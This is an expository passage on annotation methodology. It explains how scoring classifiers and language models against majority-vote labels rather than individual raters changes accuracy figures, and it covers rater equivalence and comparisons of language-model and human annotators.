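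Suppose that 60 percent of people would call each document in a set relevant, and a filter calls them all relevant. The filter agrees with 60 percent of people, but it would score 64.8 percent against the majority vote of three raters, 68.3 percent against five, and 100 percent against a very large panel. Condorcet's formula gives the same figures for raters who are right 60 percent of the time. The increase is a gain in accuracy if relevance is a matter of fact, but an error if the other 40 percent have a valid reading of the query.

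Merging labels can also reverse a comparison between two filters. Suppose that half of a collection's documents are clear, with 95 percent of raters choosing the same label, and half are borderline, with raters split 65–35. Filter A gives the popular label on every clear document and on half of the borderline ones. Filter B gives it on 90 percent of the clear documents and 70 percent of the borderline ones. B matches the majority label more often than A does (80 percent against 75), but A matches an individual rater's label more often on average (72.5 percent against 71).

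| Scored against | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| One rater at a time | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| Majority of three | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| Majority of five | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Filter A pleases more people because its mistakes are on documents where about a third of people agree with it. Scoring against a large panel's majority vote counts a mistake on a document that splits the panel 65–35 as heavily as one on a document that splits it 95–5, so filter B scores higher.

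Resnick and colleagues say the appropriate kind of score depends on two conditions. The first, which they call objectivity, is that each item has a right answer. The second, equanimity, is that a mistake does the same harm whether the item was obvious or borderline. If either condition fails, they recommend scoring against one rater at a time. If both hold, the project should score against the right answers, which it should get for at least a sample of items, for example from biopsies in radiology. A majority label is a reasonable substitute only when both conditions hold and the right answers can't be obtained, which they think is uncommon.

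For relevance, the first condition depends on the query. If the query asks who invented the World Wide Web, a passage either names the inventor or doesn't, so when two raters disagree, one of them has made a mistake. The query "dog day afternoon meaning" has no correct answer for a majority to find. The second condition usually fails in web search, because people lose trust in a search engine that returns obvious nonsense but forgive one that returns a doubtful page. It is more likely to hold when a lawyer must hand over every matching document, because the court may care about a missing email however hard it was to recognise.

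Careless labelling mistakes are the strongest objection to using single raters for relevance labels. The argument for single raters assumes that each label is what the rater really thinks, and Resnick and colleagues concede that careless clicks break this assumption. TREC assessors' contradictory labels for duplicate documents show that such mistakes are common even among trained raters. These mistakes make a good system look worse than it is. In one of Resnick and colleagues' simulated examples, raters are right on 80 percent of positive items and 70 percent of negative ones, and a classifier is right on 99 percent of items. The classifier scores 74 percent against a single rater and 88 percent against the majority vote of five raters.

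Resnick and colleagues reply that no panel size is safe, even when a right answer exists. In their constructed example, a single rater puts two classifiers in the correct order and a panel of three reverses it. The reversal occurs only when one classifier's accuracy on positive items is between about 95.9 and 96.1 percent, and the scores differ by about 0.001. The example proves that a larger panel can't guarantee the right order, but it's weak evidence against majority votes in practice, given how much they improve accuracy when raters' errors are independent.

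A project can reduce the problem by first asking the raters to relabel the split items, without seeing anyone else's votes, to correct mistakes. A rater who misread the passage will probably change the label, and one who was thinking of the film will repeat it. The project can then score the system against each rater's corrected labels.

The choice of raters matters as much as the scoring. The average over raters estimates how well a system serves people like them, so it is misleading if the raters differ from the system's intended users. When the goal is to satisfy the one person who asked the question, the best target is a gold judge's label.

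### How many raters a system is worth

People don't always agree with one another, so a system's score of 70 percent against single raters may be better than it sounds. Resnick and colleagues therefore compare the system with panels of people. They set aside one rater's labels for scoring and combine the labels of one or more of the other raters into a panel's answer. They score each panel against the held-out rater, which gives a curve that rises with panel size. The system's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the system's score.

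Suppose that 90 percent of people give the same label to half of the documents and 60 percent give the same label to the rest. One rater agrees with another on 67.0 percent of documents. The majority of three agrees with a further rater on 70.4 percent, the majority of five on 71.5 percent, and the majority of a very large panel on 75 percent. Two raters with ties settled by coin toss do no better than one. A filter that agrees with individual raters 70 percent of the time does slightly worse than a panel of three, so its rater equivalence is about 2.9. This corresponds to using three raters on about 90 percent of documents and two on the others. No system could agree with individual raters more than 75 percent of the time, so 70 percent is close to the best possible result.

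Resnick and colleagues calculated rater equivalence for three published systems. For each, they used log loss and a combining rule based on how often other items with the same votes got a further "yes". If 90 percent of items with two "yes" votes and one "no" got a "yes" from the next rater, the rule gives such an item a 0.9 probability of "yes".

| System | What it judged | Raters per item | Rater equivalence |
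|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's classifier | Whether Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack | 10 to 20 | 7.63 |
| CredBank's classifier | Whether news events were certainly accurate | 30 | 0.48 |
| Reddit's net upvotes | Which of two images people preferred | About 50 | 2.39 |

The classifier for news events was worth less than one rater, which was not obvious from its published precision and recall of 50 to 75 percent. Reddit's votes were worth fewer than three people, although most images had hundreds or thousands of votes. People who vote on a website don't see the same things at the same times as people who compare two images side by side.

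A system's rater equivalence depends on how it is calculated. Jigsaw's classifier had a rater equivalence of 4.24 before Resnick and colleagues rescaled its probabilities to match the labels, and 7.63 after. Its makers had placed it between groups of three and five raters, but they used a majority of ten raters as the truth and a different sample of comments. Reddit's votes had a rater equivalence of 2.39 with the better combining rule and 11.41 when the panel's answer was the share of its votes, because a panel with a weaker rule scores lower and needs more raters to match the system. Panel scores also improve more slowly as panels grow, so a small change in the system's score can change its rater equivalence by several raters. The uncertainty interval for Jigsaw's classifier was wide. A project that reports rater equivalence should also report the combining rule, the scoring measure and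 the interval.

Parry and colleagues' comparison of search systems with annotators resembles one point on such a curve. The mean of two annotators scored 0.81 against the official assessor, and the best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80, so on that collection those systems were equivalent to slightly fewer than two annotators.

### Comparing language models with people

The choice between labels merged from several raters and labels from a single rater matters most when a study asks whether a language model labels as well as a person. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Three doctoral students and 13 language models each gave yes-or-no labels to 100 texts per study, following the same instructions. The researchers compared each model with one student at a time and averaged the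 results.

Merging the students' votes first might have made the models look better without making them any more accurate. Suppose that three people and a model are each right on 80 percent of documents, that their errors are independent, and that half the documents are relevant. The model would then agree with any one person on 68 percent of documents, but with the majority vote of all three on about 74 percent.

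| Comparison | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 68% | 0.36 |
| The model with one person | 68% | 0.36 |
| The model with the majority of three people | 74% | 0.48 |

The model is exactly as good as a person, but a study that compared the third row with the first would conclude that the model was better. Merging alone adds 0.12 to alpha here, which could make a model that is slightly worse than a person seem slightly better.

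In the seven political science studies where the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had 0.29 to 0.44 with them. A gain of 0.12 from merging labels would be nearly as large as the widest gap between a model's alpha and the students', so agreement with a merged label and agreement between two people don't belong in the same ranking.

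*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language research papers report annotation, shows a similar shift. The best model agreed with the human reference on 79.9 percent of items, slightly more than two people agreed with each other (79.2 percent). Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people's individual labels from before adjudication 74.8 percent of the time. This second comparison covered 126 matched subtasks, so part of the drop may come from different items. The alphas were almost the same (0.606 and 0.602), which suggests that the mix of labels also changed.

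A fair comparison scores the model and the people against the same target. With three raters, the project can hold out each rater in turn and score the model and each of the other two against that rater's labels. Nakamura and colleagues used a similar design to see where the models failed. In the seven studies with better agreement, the models matched the held-out student on about 89 percent of the texts on which the other two agreed, and on 66 percent of the texts on which they split. Many of the "errors" against a merged label in these studies were therefore probably disagreements about the text or the instructions.

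Nakamura and colleagues suggest leaving ambiguous documents unresolved and calculating the result twice, counting them all as 0 for the lowest possible value and as 1 for the highest. If 30 of 100 documents are clearly relevant, 55 are clearly not, and 15 are ambiguous, the share of relevant documents lies between 30 and 45 percent. This range is wrong only if some of the "clear" labels are wrong. It is better to mark too many documents as ambiguous than too few, because leaving some out makes the range too narrow.

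If the range is too wide to be useful, better instructions may narrow it. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for the task about how politicians discuss an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. The three students wrote the study and had labelled the same texts before, so some of their gain may come from practice and from having written the rules. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the new wording helped.
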